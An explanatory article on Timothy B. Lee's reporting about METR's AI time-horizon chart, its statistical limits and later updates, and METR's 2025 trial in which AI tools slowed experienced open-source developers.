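# Timothy B. Lee on METR's time horizon chart and its developer productivity trial

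## How METR's time horizon works and how Lee explains it

Timothy B. Lee is a technology journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and hosts the podcast AI Summer. He has presented two results from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do. The better known is a chart of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. METR first published it in March 2025 and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's developer productivity trial, a randomized experiment from the same year, experienced open-source developers took longer to do their work when they could use AI tools. Both results bear on how fast AI is progressing, and at first sight they conflict.

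Lee (2026) explained the chart in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* on 2 April 2026, shortly after interviewing METR's Joel Becker on AI Summer. He describes the method in the free part of the article, before the part for paying subscribers.

The tasks behind the chart come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the chart's authors, told Filan that this is because the dangers METR worries about most depend on AI skill in these fields, AI companies concentrate on these fields, and a program can check the answers. He accepted that readers who took the results as a measure of general AI ability would probably overestimate it.

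### Tasks, people and models

A model's time horizon is METR's estimate of the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. This is different from how long the model can work unattended, though the two are easily confused. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

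Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, built the measure from 170 tasks in three suites. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, which take people from one minute to about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each expected to take an expert about eight hours. Early models could not do any of these tasks, so the team also wrote 66 questions, called software atomic actions, that take one to thirty seconds. One asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

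To find out how long the HCAST tasks take people, METR timed contractors who had about five years of relevant professional experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the models, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. The researchers kept only the successful attempts, 286 out of about 460, and took the geometric mean of the times for each task. Rein said they chose it because a few very slow workers would dominate an ordinary mean. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had no usable human baseline and estimated the time themselves. They handled the other suites differently. METR's own staff answered the short questions, and the clock stopped as soon as they chose an answer. Each RE-Bench problem counted as eight hours, and the pass mark was the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine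 hours on it.

Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but changes the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The contractors also didn't know the projects behind the tasks. When METR tried the method on problems from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, and someone who knows the project might need a fraction of that.

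Kwa and colleagues then tested 13 models, released between 2019 and 2025, running each about eight times on each task. Most of the models worked through a simple program that let them issue commands to a computer and see the results. The researchers scored every run as a success or a failure, so a model that got most of the way through an eight-hour problem usually received no credit.

### From success rates to a horizon

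Models do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, and METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1. In base-2 logarithms it is

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's horizon. The slope β describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is exactly one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, p depends on the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon, so going from 10 minutes to 20 minutes matters as much as going from 10 hours to 20 hours.

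For example, a model might have h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6 (both numbers are invented). A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of completing it is σ(0.6 × −2) = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. The 80% horizon comes from reversing the calculation. σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is about 2.3, so the task has to be about 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour. The same model therefore has a time horizon of one hour at 50% reliability and about 12 minutes at 80%.

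The best model in the March 2025 paper was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues put its 50% horizon at around 50 minutes in their abstract and 59 minutes in the detailed results; its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and found that the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They trusted the slope of this line more than the position of any model on it, because unusually easy tasks in the suite would raise every model's horizon together and hardly change the slope.

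Those numbers are now out of date. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The last model METR added from that suite to its public page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. METR also gave notice then that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's next round of results. The new suite includes far longer tasks than the old one, and growth is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that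 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

Both news reports also attribute a doubling time of four months to the original chart, but the headline figure in 2025 was seven months. Kwa and colleagues got a shorter doubling time, 104 days, only when they limited the analysis to models from 2024.

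### Lee's account of the chart

Lee describes the chart as a comparison of models by the complexity of the programming tasks they can complete, with human working time as the measure of complexity. He then takes the reader through five models:

| Model | Released | Human time of tasks, per Lee | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 8 |
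| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 4 |

The figures are rounded from METR's estimates, some of which have changed. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about fourteen and a half hours. In March, METR (2026) reported a modelling mistake whose correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. That fits the drop to 12 hours, though the range around that estimate is very wide. METR's FAQ still lists a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was the estimate from the original, smaller task suite. Lee's figure of three hours probably reflects the enlarged suite.

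Lee admires METR's unit of measurement, the time people need to complete a task. He contrasts it with scores on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which left little room for improvement because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers responded with harder tests. The best score on one of these, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 13.4% at first to 44.7% by April 2026. This exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but nobody can say by how much, so the two sets of scores cannot be combined into one record of progress. Lee calls METR's approach "a clever solution to this problem." It puts very easy and very hard tasks in one suite and grades them all by the time people need, so GPT-2 and GPT-5 can be placed on the same scale.

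This is a fair account of what METR was trying to do. Rein told Filan that the project began because there was no y-axis for comparing old and new benchmarks, and people had been comparing them by impression. Lee is also right that, for most tasks, METR "didn't just guess" at the human times and hired programmers to measure them. For 29% of the tasks in the 228-task suite, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in their October statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these guesses are more common among the long tasks, which are the ones that matter for the newest models.

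Lee never gives the success rate in the free text of his article. He writes that models "could complete" tasks of a certain length or were "able to finish" them, so a reader who knows nothing else will assume that GPT-5 can be relied on for three hours' worth of programming. Cotra, writing a month earlier for a similar audience, gave the rate in a few words, saying that Claude Opus 4.5 "could succeed around half the time" at tasks of about five hours.

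Without those words, readers misjudge how dependable the models are. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) compared METR's two figures for GPT-5 when the model came out, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.6, with first estimates from METR of about fourteen and a half hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. Someone deciding whether to give that model a day's work without checking it would want the 80% figure.

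The omission matters less for Lee's point about speed. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, about the same rate as the 50% horizon, so a reader who misjudged the level would still have had the right idea of the trend. It is less clear that this still holds. The 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about fourteen times for Claude Opus 4.6. If the ratio really is growing, reliable performance has improved more slowly than the headline 50% figure. But estimates for the newest models are noisy, and one model is weak evidence of a trend.

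A 50% time horizon is mostly the length at which a model can do about half of the tasks, rather than the length at which it has an even chance on every task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. In 83% of model-task pairs, all the runs ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the outcomes had been independent. Trying a failed task again will therefore often not help.

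### The 5,400-fold comparison

Because the chart measures tasks by how long they take human programmers, Lee can compare its two ends. GPT-2 could manage tasks that took about two seconds and GPT-5 could manage tasks that took around three hours, so one could say that GPT-5's tasks were 5,400 times "harder". The quotation marks are Lee's and suggest he knew the word was imprecise.

The arithmetic is right, since three hours is 10,800 seconds. But the comparison combines two versions of the measurement, because METR has no figure for GPT-2 on the enlarged suite. With the original GPT-5 estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes, the ratio is about 4,100. The two times were also measured differently. The two seconds come from METR employees choosing answers to short questions, with no time counted for understanding a project, whereas the contractors who did the long tasks started with no background and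 had to learn about the project. GPT-2 could not run in METR's testing program, so the researchers gave it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. They also noticed a jump in success rates at a task length of about one minute, where the short questions end and HCAST begins.

None of this would weaken Lee's claim much if it were only about length, because a ratio of several thousand is still enormous after some correction. But the word "harder" assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the time a human needs.

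Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead inferred each task's difficulty from which models succeeded at it, then fitted a flexible curve to see how difficulty rises with human time. Over most of the range, the relation is close to the straight line that METR assumes. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, it is nearly flat, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted success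 better than METR's approach on tasks held back from the fitting.

The largest multiple in Lee's list is the tenfold increase from GPT-4 to o1, from 4 minutes to 40, and most of that increase lies inside the flat stretch. The fourfold increase from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 lies entirely outside it and may well be the bigger advance. The full range from two seconds to three hours is 12.4 doublings, nearly four of which fall between 2 and 30 minutes.

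Removing those four and reporting a corrected ratio would be a mistake, because the difficulty scale in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis has no natural zero or unit. One can shift or stretch it without changing any prediction. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is warmer than 10, but not twice as warm. On such a scale, one can say that one gap is wider than another, but "5,400 times harder" has no definite meaning. Measuring the same progress by odds of success gives a different number. On the illustrative curve above, with β at 0.6, multiplying a model's horizon by 5,400 multiplies its odds of success on any given task by about 1,700. Lee can say that GPT-5's tasks took people thousands of times longer.

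Filan raised another reason to separate length from difficulty when he spoke with Rein. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models can already answer olympiad questions that almost no one can, but they still struggle with longer, more ordinary jobs. METR intends human time to measure something closer to the number of steps a task requires, though Rein called this idea "mushy" and did not want to claim too much for it.

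Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the straight line on the chart is an empirical finding. Their reanalysis also gives each model a general ability score, based on its results across the whole suite without any conversion into minutes. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores nearly coincided with METR's points, with an R² of 0.996, a closer match than their own improved time horizons achieved. They think this happened because the flat stretch is a small part of the range, while every task contributes to the estimate of a model's ability. METR's points may therefore be a better measure of the models' ability than of their time horizons in minutes and hours.

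## Where Lee says the chart stops being reliable

Lee gave his April 2026 article the subtitle "The most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon." He thought METR could no longer measure the newest models with much precision, and that its tasks leave out a lot of what makes real work difficult.

### The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6

METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. That placed the new model above the trend line, and Lee thought the model had done a lot to create the impression that AI progress was accelerating. But METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every seven months, an increase that large takes more than two years.

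METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails enough tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few. Cotra counted 19 tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. The hardest tasks take people about 30 hours, so METR could not test the model on 60-hour tasks.

Very few results separate a 12-hour horizon from a 66-hour one. With the illustrative slope of 0.6 used earlier, a model with a 12-hour horizon has a 31% chance of completing a 30-hour task, and a model with a 66-hour horizon has a 66% chance. If a suite had five such tasks, the weaker model would solve one or two on average and the stronger model three or four. Running the tasks again would add little information, because repeated runs of the same task usually end the same way. Joel Becker of METR told Lee on AI Summer that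 adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, which was then 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20.

The interval is lopsided for the same reason. Its top is 5.5 times the estimate of 12 hours, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the bottom. To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly draws a random selection of its tasks, recalculates the horizon, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Some selections happen to leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed, which makes the calculated horizon much longer.

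When a conventional test saturates, a chart of its scores shows progress levelling off. On MMLU, GPT-4.1's score in 2025 was only 1.5 points above the 88.7% that GPT-4o had reached a year earlier. Faulty questions keep honest scores below about 93%, and all the leading models since 2024 have scored between 88% and that ceiling. Lee points out that differences this small could be random noise, and that AI companies have stopped reporting the scores. METR's scale has no maximum, so saturation instead makes its estimates scatter, further upwards than downwards, and the chart can appear to show a leap in progress.

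Lee accepts that Claude Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models but says nobody knows how much better, so the acceleration of the previous few months might be "just a statistical artifact". The interval for Opus 4.6 would not by itself show that the model is better, since its lower end is below the estimate of about six hours for GPT-5.2. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest.

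That last point comes from a note on the method's limitations, written for METR in January 2026 by one of the main contributors to the 2025 paper, before Claude Opus 4.6 came out. The note makes much of the argument Lee later made. METR's estimate for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and the researcher had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Earlier intervals had extended about a factor of two in each direction. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) added that choices in the analysis matter more as the suite saturates. For instance, the modelling mistake METR had just corrected had distorted recent models' horizons more than those of earlier models.

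### Whether the trend is safer than the points

The January note argues that the important result was always the speed of the long-run trend, not the exact horizon of any one model. A check from November 2026 mostly supports this. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, the models' confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects all tasks alike doesn't change the trend's slope. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

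An error that grows with task length is more serious because it distorts the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger programmers. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate. The January note includes a related concern from Tom Cunningham, also at METR, that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so this could happen if METR's guesses are consistently too high or too low.

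A twofold error in the times for the long tasks hardly matters over the whole chart, because it amounts to one doubling and the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. Over a short period it matters a great deal. According to the January note, horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, a doubling every three and a half months. If METR's guesses for the long tasks were twice the true times, and its times for the shorter tasks were right, the real growth would have been threefold, or a doubling every 5.7 months, and most of the acceleration would disappear. So Lee's suspicion was reasonable, but for a reason he doesn't give in the free part of his article, where he says that METR measured the human times.

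The data available in early 2026 also could not show where the trend was heading. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis of the enlarged suite, fits four growth curves to METR's results. The curves fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

### Why METR could not simply add longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, which METR had already tried. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which announced the January enlargement, says the added long tasks made the confidence intervals for recent models significantly tighter. Three weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart, and the intervals were wider than ever. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that METR would have to build "much longer tasks".

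Lee suggests tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours. He thinks they would keep the chart useful for at least another couple of years but would be hard to get. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He also doubts METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to spend several weeks on a test.

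His $8,000 covers only one attempt, and METR typically collects about four per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, which would bring the cost of a task to $32,000. In the original study, more than a third of the attempts failed and gave METR no usable completion time. Twenty such tasks would cost at least $640,000 in wages.

Money would not solve every problem, because it is not obvious what counts as a month-long task. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are more like that set of problems than they look. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but they can divide a month's work on a program fairly well, and they should nearly always divide a project of several years. If long projects are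 mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the shorter tasks. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, but that it could work for a surprisingly large class of software. The number of human hours such a project takes would then be a poor measure of how hard it is for an AI.

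Nguyen and Fithian have a statistical version of the same worry. There is no a priori reason to expect that tasks will keep getting steadily harder for an AI as the time they take humans increases beyond 30 hours. Difficulty might level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply, and METR's usual method would not detect the change.

### Work that a program cannot grade

Lee's other argument would apply even if METR had unlimited money for long tasks. Like most AI tests, METR's suite uses tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Work in an office or laboratory is often connected to other work and depends on other people. The goal may be unclear or change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Lee expects these complications to matter more as AI moves from tasks of hours to tasks of weeks and months. Nobody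 has a good way to measure performance on such work, partly because people struggle to judge the human workers who do it. He therefore thinks the abilities researchers can measure may increasingly diverge from the ones people care about.

METR accepts most of the premises. On its public page, METR calls the tasks "cleaner" than real paid work and reports that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. In later work, agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

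The January note also gives a reason for the divergence that Lee does not mention. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program grades the attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Companies can train on any task that METR can grade automatically. To build a gradable test that does not overestimate real performance at all, METR would have to make more realistic exercises than the companies make for training, which the note calls hard. If so, the gap exists partly because companies can train directly for the measured abilities but only indirectly for the others, and not only because tasks are getting longer.

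Time horizon estimates are much longer for software tasks that are well specified or easy to check. In March, when METR's estimate for the best model was 12 hours, Cotra thought that AI agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software projects. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. These projects would have taken a person weeks or months. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that by the end of 2026 AIs will succeed half the time on fairly difficult software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take people years to decades. The prediction covers only tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check and that don't need many new ideas.

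These are informed guesses, and neither Cotra nor Redwood Research had a timed set of tasks to test them on. They still support Lee's view that ease of checking has a large effect on what AI can do. They also complicate his grouping of METR's suite with the easily checked tests. Cotra says METR's tasks are not very precisely specified, and some real software projects are easier to check. The chart probably understates what AI can do on those projects.

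The chart overstates ability in other kinds of work. According to the January note, horizons for maths are similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. The method fails altogether for some kinds of work, where a model has no meaningful time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt with questions about videos, where the time humans took did little to predict whether a model would succeed, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that ran into the same problem across a broad range of economically valuable tasks.

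### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published results from a new suite, which ease Lee's worry about precision more than his worry about messy work. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper ends with "are getting harder to measure", which is almost the title Lee chose in April.

METR added tasks far longer than the old ones, though Lee had thought this would be very difficult. It avoided the cost largely by estimating how long the tasks would take people. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, very close to the 104 days (3.4 months) that Kwa and colleagues had found for models from 2024 onwards. The faster pace has now appeared in two rather different task suites, so it is unlikely to result from a few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 happened to solve.

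Lee had also projected from the older trend, a doubling every six or seven months, that models would complete 40-hour tasks some time in 2027. GPT-6 Astra did so in 2026. A week-long horizon in the autumn also makes the top of the Claude Opus 4.6 interval, 66 hours, look implausible, because the best models would have to have got worse since February. An estimate near 12 hours fits the later result well, although the two suites are not strictly comparable.

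The estimated human times are the weak point. If METR's staff overestimate the length of a week-long task by more than that of a day-long one, the doubling time will be too short, as in Cunningham's objection to the 2025 figures. METR has replaced much of the uncertainty from having too few hard tasks with uncertainty about how long the hard tasks take. This is probably an improvement, since the estimates would have to be badly wrong, and more wrong for longer tasks, to move the doubling time from 3.6 months back to seven.

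METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, choosing ones that matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

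The two news reports differ about how far short the models fell. Faisal writes that no model cleared METR's bar on work that needs judgment, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being one a researcher would want to use. On either account, models that can do a week of programming could not reliably do work that is part of the job for METR's staff, which is the kind of gap Lee described.

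It is harder to say whether the gap is growing, as Lee feared. The test designs improved over the year, but METR has no common scale for comparing that improvement with a doubling of the time horizon. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Some evidence that it is growing comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on those in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected from METR's chart. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of early September, Naam projected a horizon of 26.7 hours from the chart. He says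 this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the chart.

The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. Naam inferred the horizons on his side of the comparison from the models' scores on a broader index of AI ability; METR did not measure them. He also considers the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, which would strongly affect an 80% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, even a perfect model succeeds only 80% of the time, and a slightly imperfect one has no 80% horizon. METR removes broken tasks from its suite when it finds them, but employees assign tasks without knowing whether they can be done.

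## The trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers

METR had seen a gap of this kind in 2025, when it timed experienced programmers at their ordinary work and found that AI tools made them slower. Lee did not write his own analysis of the trial at the time. In July 2025 he sent his readers Steve Newman's *Not So Fast* (2025) with a short note, saying he "had been thinking about covering the study" before he came across Newman's "excellent writeup". He described the result as a 19% reduction in productivity. This is slightly off, because METR found that tasks took 19% more time, which means 16% fewer tasks per hour.

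The result went against what Lee had been hearing. After talking to software developers and product managers, he wrote in late May that "we're on the verge of dramatic changes" in how people create software (Lee, 2025, *Claude-powered coding tools are poised to transform programming*).

### What the trial measured

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks of up to two hours, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.

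The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes after another developer reviewed the work.

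Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or the number of changes people submitted. Both can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write wordier code or lead people to split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by fixing the tasks before the random draw. The researchers then estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε.

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, used as a proxy for the task's difficulty, and ε is random variation. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.174. The raw averages differ by more, 34%, because random assignment put slightly longer tasks in the AI group, and the equation corrects for that.

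The 95% confidence interval for the extra time runs from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had saved them 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the developers believed it had taken 80. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. TIME reported that Rein, one of the trial's authors, wrote on X that he had doubted the study was worth running because a speedup seemed obvious.

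The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell which tasks would take longer but misjudged how AI would affect the time. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be part of why it felt faster. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

Time per task is only one part of productivity. With AI, developers wrote 47% more code for each hour of forecast work, but line counts vary so much that this could be chance (p = 0.16). The researchers saw no obvious difference in quality. A company needs finished software, and faster coding does not necessarily produce more of it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release correspondingly more software.

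### Why the developers were slower

According to Newman, the tools slowed developers down because the AI's code was generally not good enough for these projects. Developers would prompt the model, wait, read the result, throw it away and try again, and they often ended up writing the code themselves. This took more time than they saved on writing and research. Newman thinks the trial was a hard setting for AI, with huge codebases, strict style rules, and developers who already worked very quickly on code they knew. He also believes some of the stories of enormous gains, because small new projects have none of these difficulties.

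Becker and colleagues reach much the same view. They examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test the causes separately, so these findings are only suggestive.

Large projects and unreliable AI were two likely causes of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. AI also slowed them more on the kinds of task they already knew well. One developer, who was new to a feature called Git hooks, thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said an agent could never beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. Much of what these developers knew was undocumented, for instance that an odd-looking line had to stay so the program would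 work with old data.

The developers' over-optimism about AI probably contributed too. They were free not to use it, so if they had judged its value correctly, it should never have slowed them down.

One participant is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a million-line project that imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript. This developer did 19 tasks on weekends in March and April 2025. Writing a large batch of tests with AI took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the estimated one hour. The models didn't pick up the project's conventions, despite many examples in neighbouring folders, so the maintainer had to keep checking their work and rewriting the prompt. Eventually the agent would produce three or four good tests in a row before going wrong again. The maintainer found this more fun than writing near-identical tests by hand, but didn't think it was faster. A single task proves little,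 though, because the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, both with and without AI.

The most common objection is that 16 developers are too few. The researchers randomised tasks rather than people, which gave them 246 observations, but the interval still only just excludes zero, and it widens somewhat when the calculation also accounts for chance in which developers took part. The evidence that AI slowed these developers at all is therefore fairly weak, though there is much stronger evidence that their forecasts were wrong, because the 24% saving they predicted lies far outside the interval.

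Critics also point out that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Those who had were slowed about as much as the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The paper originally showed a speedup of about 25% for the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this person down. With both included, the estimate for very experienced users is roughly zero, but two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

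METR checked several other possible distortions:

| Possible distortion | Check | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misreported their times | Use the length of screen recordings | 25%, against 24% from reported times on the same tasks |
| Developers abandoned some tasks after the draw | Keep only developers who finished all the tasks they had committed to | 21% |
| 27 tasks had no completed review | Make extreme assumptions about review time in each direction | 14% and 23% |
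| Some developers had to leave their usual editor | Keep only those with similar editors in both conditions | 24% |

The researchers couldn't rule out a bias in who signed up. Programmers who rely heavily on AI might not have joined because they didn't want to do half their tasks without it, and one participant said they would probably decline another such study for this reason.

### How both of METR's results can be true

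Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a time horizon of roughly one hour. METR (2025) knew that the slowdown looked inconsistent with its recent finding that AI could complete tasks of one to two hours. It worried that people would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools are not generally useful.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take newcomers to a project, while the developers in the trial already knew their projects well. When METR compared the two groups, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a developer in the trial two hours would take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours. On the illustrative curve with a slope of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 4% to 12% chance of completing it. The ratio may well differ for other projects, but even a much smaller one would make many of the trial's tasks longer than the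 model's horizon.

The horizon also describes an AI working alone, whereas the trial, as AI Engineer notes in its account of a talk by Becker, measured what happens when developers can use AI in their existing work. In that setting failed attempts cost time. Suppose a developer tries the AI first, spends c minutes on prompting, waiting and checking, and does the task by hand if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p and the task takes T minutes by hand, the expected time is

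c + (1 − p)T,

so the AI saves time only if c is less than pT. Take invented figures of T = 100, c = 39 and p = 0.2. The task then takes 119 minutes on average, a 19% slowdown. If a better model raises p to 0.6 and nothing else changes, it takes 79 minutes. A slowdown in early 2025 is thus compatible with rapidly rising horizons, and if horizons keep rising the slowdown should eventually become a saving.

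Scoring differs as well. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often get the core of a task right on several of the trial's projects. But it typically left out documentation and tests or broke the style rules. A program that checks only whether the code works would accept some of this code, which a maintainer would reject.

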